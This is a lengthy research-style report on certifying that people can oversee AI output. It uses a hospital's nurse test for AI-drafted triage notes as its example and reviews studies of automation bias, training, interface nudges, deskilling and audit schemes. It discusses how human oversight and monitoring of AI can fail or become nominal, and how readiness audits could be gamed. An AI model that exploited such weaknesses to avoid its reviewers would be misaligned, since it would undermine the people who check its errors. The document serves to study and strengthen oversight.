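| Population | All 40 registered nurses on the triage rota. A nurse who joins later takes the individual test before using the tool. |
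| Task | Read the model's draft beside a recorded patient's history, vital signs and video, then sign, correct or discard it. A draft is wrong if it has a dangerous error in allergies, vital signs, main complaint or urgency that the recording contradicts. |
| Conditions | At a triage desk with the hospital's own software, during a normal shift pattern. Three minutes per draft, with typical interruptions. Nurses don't know how many drafts are wrong. |
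| Model version | The exact model, instructions and screen design that the hospital will use. |
| Measures | Catch rate, false-rejection rate and number of spoiled drafts. |
| Threshold for the department | With 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 90% and a false-rejection rate of at most 10%. No more than 8 spoiled drafts in total. |
| Threshold for each nurse | At least 9 of 10 wrong drafts caught, at most 4 of 40 right drafts rejected, and none spoiled. |
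| Sample size | 50 drafts per nurse in two sessions, which gives 400 wrong and 1,600 right drafts in all. Cases come from a large bank, so that a few easy errors can't decide the result. |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as the model, its instructions or the screen changes. |

The feature stays off until the department passes, and a nurse who fails the individual test has to train and try again with new cases. The whole exercise would take about 100 hours of nurses' time.

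The 400 wrong drafts provide less evidence than 400 independent trials, because a nurse who misses one error is more likely to miss another. Statisticians correct for this with:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of drafts, m is the number per nurse, and ρ measures how similar one nurse's results are to each other. With 10 wrong drafts per nurse and a ρ of 0.1, the 400 drafts give about as much information as 211 independent ones. The department would then have to catch about 372 of the 400, or 93%, for the hospital to be 95% confident that the true catch rate is at least 90%.

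The individual test is only a rough screen. A nurse who misses 20% of wrong drafts has a 38% chance of passing by catching at least 9 out of 10, while one who misses only 5% has a 9% chance of failing. The hospital can gather more evidence on each nurse later, for example by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in her normal work.

The test also uses a high share of wrong drafts, one in five, whereas in real use it may be one in fifty. Finding errors often gives nurses a reason to keep looking, so they could catch a smaller share of errors on the ward than in the test. With a realistic share of errors, each nurse would have to review 500 drafts to see 10 wrong ones.

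The expiry rule would be hard to follow if the developer updated the model without notice, so the hospital should negotiate a fixed version or advance warning. It should run the new test even if the update improves the model. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which a more accurate model could make the human-AI team less effective, because people found its mistakes harder to predict.

### READY: qualifying a human-AI configuration

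The hospital's nurses read every draft, but an organisation with more cases than its reviewers can read might prefer to send them only the doubtful ones. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, designed a method for deciding when this is acceptable. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). An organisation chooses a reliability target, finds the cheapest rule for human review that should meet it, and tests that rule on new cases.

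They demonstrated READY on audits of hospital records. An AI agent received a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or find that the data were lacking or the case medically ambiguous, and it had to state its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence reached a set threshold, the system accepted the answer. Otherwise, the case would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

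R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases that the system accepts without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician resolves correctly. If each review costs about the same, the rule that sends the fewest cases to a clinician is the cheapest.

Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, aiming five percentage points above the target as a safety margin. They then froze the threshold and applied it to the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound reached the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the review rules qualified with the five-point margin and 46% without it.

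At a target of 76%, the method separated two systems that looked almost identical on their own:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without human review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest clinician success rate at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. The formula implies that Sonnet 5 was right in about 84% of the cases accepted without review, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

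Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, but one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so only by sending every case to a clinician. It used just five different confidence values, and no other threshold among them was good enough. GLM-5.2 was the one system that failed. It sent only 10.9% of cases for review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower bound of 72.5% was too low. Better clinicians couldn't have changed that result, because they would have seen too few of its cases.

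Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would resolve 90% of the cases they received, without having any clinician review cases in the experiment. They make clear that every qualification depends on this assumption. Under it, no system could exceed 90% reliability, and at a target of 85% every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a clinician. Real reviewers might do worse than 90%, since the cases that reach them are often hard, and automation bias could lead them to accept the agent's wrong answers.

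The last row of the table effectively turns the assumption into a pass mark for the reviewers. If a hospital tested its clinicians on the cases each system would send them and could be confident that they resolved at least 75%, it could use Sonnet 5 at this target but not GPT-5.4. This is a better way to set a threshold than picking a round number, because the pass mark follows from the reliability the hospital wants and the behaviour of its chosen model.

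READY is less useful when people check everything. If a nurse reads every triage draft, c is zero and the formula reduces to R = h. The reliability of the whole system is then the nurse's own success rate, which is the quantity assumed in the experiment and measured by the hospital's criterion.

Chatrath and colleagues also set rules for when a result expires. If only the target, the cost of review or the assumed skill of reviewers changes, an organisation can recalculate the result from its existing records. If it changes the definition of a correct answer, it can rescore old runs that contain enough information. A material change to the model, its tools or the kind of patient requires new runs. The hospital could copy these rules, except that its nurses would also have to retake the test after a change of model, because their old decisions concerned a different model's drafts.

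### How does a written AI-literacy test compare?

Many employers will prefer a written test because it is cheap and they can give it to everyone. A typical question might be whether a language model can invent facts. A nurse who answers correctly may still miss an invented allergy in a draft she signs at four in the morning.

| | Written AI-literacy test | READY's audit experiment | The hospital's criterion |
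|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | What a person knows about AI | The reliability of one AI system under one review rule | Whether nurses catch one model's errors and keep its good drafts |
| Evidence about people | Their answers to questions | None, reviewers' success is an assumption | Their decisions on realistic cases |
| Tied to a model version | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Main cost | Perhaps an hour per person | 12,000 runs of AI systems | About 100 hours of nurses' time, plus preparing the cases |
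| How someone could pass without being ready | Memorising the answers | Overestimating the reviewers | Being more careful in the test than on the ward |

A written test is still the better way to check whether a nurse knows who may switch the system off, how to report a fault, and which patients the tool isn't meant for, since these situations may be too rare to appear among 50 drafts. The hospital could require a nurse to pass a short written test before she takes the practical one. A high written score shouldn't make up for a low practical score, because a nurse who catches only six out of ten wrong drafts isn't ready to sign triage notes, even if she can explain automation bias perfectly.

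## Does training make people better at catching AI errors?

Under the hospital's criterion for triage notes, a nurse who fails the individual test must train and retake it. That only makes sense if training can teach her to catch the model's errors, and experiments so far only weakly support this. Short lessons change how people treat AI advice, but sometimes they just make people reject more of it, whether it is right or wrong.

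### Trained doctors and wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six fictitious cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the doctors the original recommendations and gave the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), trained doctors should have been able to identify these errors.

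*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors' reasoning scored an average of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The reviewers who scored the reasoning didn't know which advice a doctor had received. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

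Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the doctors with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did was probably larger.

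The trial shows that a 20-hour course doesn't make doctors immune to automation bias. It can't show how much the course helped, if at all, because every participant had taken it.

An earlier trial by the same team has the same limitation. LUMS reports that among 58 trained doctors, those who used GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who used conventional online resources. Qazi (2026) credits the improvement to "a structured AI literacy intervention" in the abstract of a talk, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* But both groups had taken the course, and Akhtar (2025) registered the trial, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, as a test of giving trained doctors access to ChatGPT-4o. The 28-point difference is good evidence that the tool helps trained doctors, but it doesn't measure the effect of the training.

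The talk abstract also describes the control group in the automation-bias trial as unassisted, although those doctors had error-free advice from ChatGPT. The 14-point gap is therefore between doctors given error-free advice and doctors given advice that was partly wrong. We can't infer from it whether the second group would have done better with no AI.

### What a short lesson changes

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to two groups. One group read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The comparison group read only a general introduction. Each pupil then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of them wrong.

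Pupils who had read the full text adopted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also ignored 37% of the right recommendations, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. The pupils who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so a hospital that relied on course feedback forms would have judged the lesson a success.

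The experiment was very small, and pupils spent only about four minutes on the full text. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which equally brief texts worked. In one, a five-minute lesson reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the other, people relied less on the AI's wrong advice after being warned that it performed worse on unfamiliar data. With this kind of warning, people know when to be suspicious. A nurse can use a warning that a model often gets children's normal heart rates wrong, but a general warning that language models make mistakes gives her no reason to doubt one draft more than another.

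General encouragement to be sceptical may backfire. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Urging them to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

A longer and more practical lesson produced better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why they fail, discussed faulty answers together, and then practised in small groups. In each exercise, they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, evaluated the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended the workshop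 used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. This is encouraging, but Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but were absent for the test, and 19 from the original sample didn't finish all the exercises. There were only two days between the workshop and the test, so the study can't show whether the habits lasted.

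Much of the pupils' improvement was in skills used before or after the point at which a reviewer has to catch an error. A pupil who completes a vague prompt prevents a bad answer, and one who asks a follow-up question may repair it. A triage nurse would have less use for prompting skills if the hospital's software wrote the prompts. But practice in checking answers against a clear goal is close to what her job requires, and it is a more promising basis for a course than another text about how models work.

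Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils about their familiarity with ChatGPT and its limits. The pupils' answers were almost uncorrelated with their final scores (r = 0.01), which is another reason to test what people do instead of asking how ready they feel.

### Changing the screen

Qazi's group then tested whether extra on-screen information could help doctors who had already trained. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half the doctors, chosen at random, saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. They also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families.

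The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had trained, so the signals provided a benefit beyond that of the course. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light also gives doctors a second automated signal to trust, and it may be green beside a wrong diagnosis if all three models make the same mistake. A hospital that adds such a light should also test its nurses with cases where the light is wrong.

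Other interface changes simply make people follow the AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how people used advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw what it concluded from each type of data, with explanations. People relied appropriately on the AI in 61.8% of decisions with the plain interface and 66.9% with the full one.

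That no longer looks like better judgment when right and wrong advice are counted separately. For both this experiment and the Estonian pupils, the table subtracts the false-rejection rate from the catch rate, as in the hospital's criterion.

| Experiment | Condition | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | General introduction | 44% | 19% | 25 points |
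| Puppart and Aru | Full AI-literacy text | 51% | 37% | 14 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Overall advice only | 44% | 32% | 12 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Full interface | 35% | 23% | 13 points |

The text made pupils more suspicious of all the AI's advice, and the full interface made people more accepting of all of it, but neither made them noticeably better at telling good advice from bad. The full interface improved the overall result only because the AI was usually right. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, it would have lowered their score.

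Explanations alone did little for clinicians in an experiment with a deliberately biased AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The AI's predictions reduced their accuracy to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it to only 63.9%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. Paying people for correct answers also had a limited effect in an experiment with a model that was usually wrong, described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Payment raised the accuracy of people using the AI from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% right.

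Interventions improved reliance in seven of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. A hospital that buys a course or a new screen design therefore has a real chance of making reliance worse. Before and after the change, it should measure how often staff accept wrong AI advice and how often they reject correct advice.

### Can professional experience replace AI training?

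A hospital might hope that its most experienced nurses need no training, since they know what a sick patient looks like. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

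| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the experts resisted them more often than the others did, but were still right less than half the time. A readiness test that contained only correct advice would therefore have missed the difference between a novice and an expert. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures don't predict how many cancers radiologists miss in practice.

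Experience also helped tutors who made teaching decisions with AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when participants saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong in 66% of the cases where the label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. When the AI explained its reasoning in text, the tutors had no significant advantage.

The problem may be smaller in daily work than in these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some real patients used a chatbot to prepare for seeing a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had been involved, so the doctors probably weren't copying its assessments wholesale. But nobody planted errors in this trial, and doctors can adopt a wrong diagnosis even when they write notes in their own words.

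### What happens when a reliable model gets worse?

People who have learned to rely on a good system may keep relying on it after it gets worse, for example when an update introduces a fault. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, November 2026) proposes a stress test for this problem that measures how well people do before and after the AI's advice becomes unreliable. Liu applied the measure to five public datasets covering 1,074 people and ran no new experiment.

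The clearest results come from chess, where participants chose moves with advice from an AI. For some of them, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the first 20 of 30 rounds. Their final moves were good 69.6% of the time in the ten rounds before the change, 20.8% in the next five, and 32.8% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing any advice showed no comparable drop, so they could still play as well as before but kept accepting bad moves from the AI.

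Among participants whose starting scores were high enough to analyse, only about 8% got back to 90% of their earlier performance. Ten rounds is a short time to adapt, but a fall from 80% to 20% is also easier to notice than the small decline a software update might cause. The hospital's rule that a result expires whenever the model changes looks sensible in light of this experiment, since a nurse may trust the new version as much as she trusted the old one.

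In two other datasets, people first gave their own answer and then saw the AI's. On questions where the AI was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, and from 51% to 44% among people with an average of 15.5 years of experience in dermatology. The dermatology group kept 85% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its advice only 10% of the time. So some of their resistance to the AI's errors came from ignoring it, which would also deprive patients of its help.

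A fourth dataset, on planning trips, shows why the hospital should record what nurses would decide without the model. People did much worse on complex trips when the AI's advice was misleading, but most of that difference was already there before they saw the advice. Average accuracy on these questions was 47% before the advice and 46% after it. An assessor who looked only at final answers would have blamed the AI for errors that were mostly due to the difficulty of the questions.

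In the fifth dataset, 249 people recruited online solved two sets of logic problems, and some followed a tutorial in between. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial reduced the error in their self-assessment by about a third. But it made no detectable difference to accuracy when the AI was wrong. The estimated effect was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0), so the data can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. A hospital that only asked nurses to predict their scores might conclude that such a tutorial had prepared them to check the AI, even if they caught no more of its errors.

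Liu had already inspected the datasets while developing the measure, which makes it easier to find results that fit. The comparison between art and dermatology is especially weak, because both the tasks and the people differed. The chess result is much stronger, since the experimenters controlled the change in quality.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the human alone was better than the AI alone.

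A hospital that would never let a model write triage notes unchecked should compare nurses using the model with nurses working alone, and the analysis is somewhat encouraging on that comparison. If the hospital is considering letting the model work alone, it also needs to know whether the nurse's changes improve the notes. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI in them was far weaker than today's models.

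Later work has found human-AI teams that do better than the person or the AI alone. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams got 81.7% of questions right. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and choosing the best AI on each team for each question would have given about three quarters. In the most common kind of success, a person started with a wrong answer and switched to a correct one from the AI. People gave a final answer that differed from both AI responses only 7.7% of the time.

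Reviewers also did well in a legal task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns judgments that courts issue against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant, reviewers checked the legal requirements more accurately than they did alone, and generally more accurately than the assistant did. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some. Checking a document against explicit requirements may be easier than checking a diagnosis, because a reviewer knows what to look for.

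People helped less on questions that an AI was unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sent 122 such questions to people. One form of AI assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians who review an AI's doubtful cases have a 90% success rate, and these results are a good reason to test that assumption.

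Practice with feedback might explain some of these differences. A nurse who is never told that she signed a wrong draft has little chance to learn which drafts to doubt. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies, only six of which included feedback on whether participants' decisions were right. A reanalysis of the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that explanations improve results mainly when people also get this feedback. But studies with feedback may differ from the others in many ways, so experimenters would need to randomise feedback to be sure.

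Feedback can't supply information that neither the person nor the AI has. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models the benefit of AI as depending partly on how much its evidence overlaps with the human's. In simulation, giving the AI the right amount of trust raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with a strong AI and by almost nothing with a weak one. If a nurse and an AI both work from a chart that omits a penicillin allergy, better calibrated trust won't reveal the allergy, so the nurse would have to ask the patient.

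### Does readiness last?

Someone who passes a test may later lose the skill needed to check the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

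The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of initial training probably doesn't explain the result. Deskilling may explain it, and the trade publication Medical Economics treats it as a documented case. But the researchers didn't assign AI to centres at random and had no similar centres without it for comparison. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors' workload may have changed.

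The study also measured how well doctors find growths unaided, not whether they notice when the AI is wrong. The skills are related, because a doctor who stops searching the screen for herself won't find what the AI misses. A triage nurse could lose her skill the same way if she went months without writing a note from scratch. The hospital could check for this by having her write some notes without the model when she first qualifies and when she retakes the test.

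*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. New users let the agent carry out all its actions without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for newer users.

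Anthropic interprets these numbers to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible way to supervise a capable agent. But the same numbers could come from users who have become careless about approvals and give the agent harder tasks, which need more interruptions. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group.

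The data show how people's behaviour differs with experience, but not whether they have become more skilled. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could be stopping every dangerous action or none of them. To measure skill, researchers would have to know which of the agent's actions were harmful and count how many of those the users stopped.

### Can required oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Many governments allow a controversial algorithm on the condition that an official reviews its output. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do this checking, because they accept wrong recommendations and often override correct ones.

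If he is correct, the requirement fails to protect anyone and gives a government a reason to adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have had trouble defending. It also shifts responsibility from the people who bought or built the system to the official who signed the decision. In the hospital, a nurse who signs a note with an invented allergy could be blamed for a fault that the developer knew about, even though the hospital gave her 30 seconds to read the note.

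The experiments on trained doctors and radiologists support Green's doubts about people's ability to check AI. But the reviewers of default judgments caught most of the AI's mistakes. Whether people can oversee an AI seems to depend on the task, the system and the conditions, so a law that simply requires a competent overseer, as the EU AI Act does, can't guarantee effective oversight.

The natural reply is that organisations should test whether oversight works instead of assuming it does, as Kulveit and colleagues recommend for human-AI teams in general. Under the hospital's criterion, having a nurse in the room is no longer enough to justify the triage tool.

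Green would accept much of this reply. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve that case. This is close to a readiness gate, except that a good test result wouldn't be enough to allow deployment. Even if officials were excellent at spotting errors in a program that predicts which defendants will reoffend, a community could reasonably decide that no program should influence who goes to jail.

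A test could also become the kind of cover that Green warns about. Suppose the hospital's nurses catch only 70% of dangerous errors. The hospital could lower the pass mark to 70% and tell patients that certified nurses check every note. It could instead keep the tool switched off, ask the developer to fix the most common errors, or give nurses more time per draft and test them again.

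## How can readiness be audited?

An outside auditor can check how reliable a hospital's readiness certificate is by looking at how the hospital tested its nurses and how the nurses work on the ward. The table lists the evidence an auditor might collect, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A manager signed a statement that the nurses are ready | Whether the manager checked | Signing without looking |
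| Training records | Nurses attended a course | Whether they learned anything | Clicking through the slides, or logging in for a colleague |
| Test scores | Nurses knew the answers, or caught planted errors, on the day | How they work when tired, rushed or unobserved | Leaking the cases, choosing easy ones, or allowing endless retakes |
| Observed performance | Nurses catch errors during real shifts | Errors too rare to turn up during the audit | Adding staff for the audit, or planting obvious errors |
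| Outcomes in use | What happened to patients | Harm that nobody noticed or traced to a note | Not reporting incidents |

An attestation, such as those OpenAI requires from Daybreak customers, is weak evidence of skill, but it makes someone answerable if it is false. Outcomes matter most, but a hospital has none until it starts using the tool. Outcomes can therefore justify keeping or withdrawing the tool, but the initial decision to deploy it has to rest on tests and a closely watched pilot.

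Established licences combine several kinds of evidence. Pilots and nuclear operators need a minimum education and minimum hours of supervised operation, and drivers who passed their exams can still lose their licences for poor performance (Lohn, 2020, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*).

An auditor can often learn more by comparing two kinds of evidence than from either alone. If every nurse passed the test but the night shift hasn't corrected a single draft in a month, something is wrong with the test or with the shift. Noticing this requires the software's logs. Legara and colleagues list the capacity to keep an audit trail as one sign that an institution is ready, and warn that human review can become nominal.

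### Doctors who knew the rule

A US drug safety programme shows how much people's conduct can differ from their paperwork. It covers fast-acting products, such as lozenges and sprays, that deliver the powerful opioid fentanyl through the lining of the mouth or nose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them only for sudden bouts of cancer pain in patients who already take opioids around the clock. In anyone else, any dose could cause life-threatening breathing problems.

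In March 2012 the FDA introduced a readiness gate for these drugs, the Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (TIRF REMS). Before they could prescribe the drugs, doctors had to complete training, including a knowledge test, and certify that they understood the risks. Pharmacists and patients also had to enrol.

For *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) examined 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the programme. The documents' knowledge figures come from surveys of enrolled people after enrolment, not from the enrolment test. After one year, 87.4% of prescribers correctly answered that the drugs were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance, and after five years 91.8% did. The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed that 65% would show adequate understanding.

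Insurance claims in the four-year report, by contrast, showed that 12,916 of 25,322 patients who received the drugs (51%) had no recent record of enough opioid use to count as tolerant. A year later, the share was between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product.

Both sources have limitations. Only 5.8% of the prescribers contacted over the five years answered before the surveys closed, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest. Claims can miss opioids that a patient got in other ways, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method of identifying tolerant patients. But only enormous errors in the claims could reconcile the two sets of figures. In December 2017 the FDA concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal or most of its objectives.

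Some doctors may have broken the rules knowingly. In the four-year survey, 34.2% of prescribers reported giving the drugs to opioid-tolerant patients for long-term pain that wasn't caused by cancer, which went against their training. The most common reasons were that the drugs worked, that they acted quickly and that other medicines had failed. A year later, only 18.4% of prescribers wrongly believed that the FDA had approved this use. These surveys covered different people, but they suggest that many doctors disagreed with the rule and that another knowledge test would not have changed their minds. A triage nurse may likewise know to ask each patient about allergies but skip the question when the queue is long.

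The programme was also poorly set up to catch offenders. The manufacturers were responsible for monitoring compliance, but they profited from each prescription. They could suspend prescribers, but Rollman and colleagues found no report of anyone losing access for inappropriate prescribing. The FDA did not request the claims analysis until August 2015, more than three years after the programme began.

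The FDA even weakened one of the attestations. Doctors originally had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgment, the FDA replaced it with a statement that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance meant. An auditor could have checked the original statement against the patient's records, but the new one only confirmed knowledge that most doctors already had.

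The gate may still have done some good. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, analysed claims from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by a relative 22.5% when the programme started, and then by about 2% a month. Their definition of tolerance was less strict than the manufacturers', so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the manufacturers' figures.

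Total prescribing fell by 26.7% at first but began to rise again after about a year. It eventually returned to its earlier level even though fewer doctors were prescribing, so those who remained must have written more prescriptions each. The study had no comparison group of similar drugs without such a programme, though opioid prescribing in general did not drop suddenly at the same time.

The FDA changed the rules in December 2020. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers*, doctors now had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies had to verify it before dispensing the drug. The FDA also set up a patient registry and required existing prescribers to retrain, take a knowledge assessment and enrol again. Checking each prescription as well as each prescriber is a sensible response to doctors who know the rule but don't follow it. The hospital could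 similarly require the nurse to record the patient's own answer about allergies before the software lets her sign.

It is hard to tell how well the stricter version worked because few patients were left to study. Fewer than 150 people were taking the drugs by September 2024, when manufacturers stopped making them for reasons unrelated to any FDA request.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Many airports test their security screeners during ordinary work, because real bombs are so rare that a screener could miss every one for years without anyone finding out. They use threat image projection, software that adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

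Under EU rules, a screener who detects too few of these images has to retrain, and at many airports he must pass a test before he can return to work, so passing this readiness gate once does not clear him permanently.

A hospital has a similar reason to put seeded errors in its nurses' drafts. Suppose an auditor wants to see a nurse handle 59 wrong drafts, the number she must catch without a miss to meet the earlier 5% standard. If the model errs in 2% of cases, the auditor can expect to need this many ordinary drafts:

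59 ÷ 0.02 = 2,950

If 40 nurses share 100,000 notes a year, each handles 2,500, so collecting the 2,950 drafts needed as evidence on one nurse would take about 14 months. Someone would also have to check every draft against the patient's real history, because nobody would know beforehand which were wrong.

Seeding removes the second problem because the auditor knows where the planted errors are. It reduces the number of drafts needed only if the hospital plants errors more often than the model makes them. If the hospital plants errors in 2% of drafts, the auditor still needs 2,950 drafts to collect 59 planted errors, but at 4% the auditor needs only 1,475. The reduction is much greater for rare errors. If the model invents a drug allergy once in 1,000 drafts, collecting 59 natural examples would take about 59,000 drafts.

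### How good a measure are the fakes?

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied almost 1.2 million seeded images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of chance. A reliability of 0.7 is acceptable for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual.

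The standard formula for how much longer a test has to be to raise its reliability from r₁ to r₂ is:

k = r₂(1 − r₁) ÷ (r₁(1 − r₂))

In the first half-year of the study, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Reaching 0.9 would take k = 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.1), or about 3.9 times as many, which is roughly 360 images per screener. By the last half-year the requirement had doubled to 728 images, and no screener saw that many. Average scores had risen above 90%, leaving little difference between screeners to measure. The screeners may have become better at the job, or they may have learned to recognise the fake images, which the airport replaced slowly.

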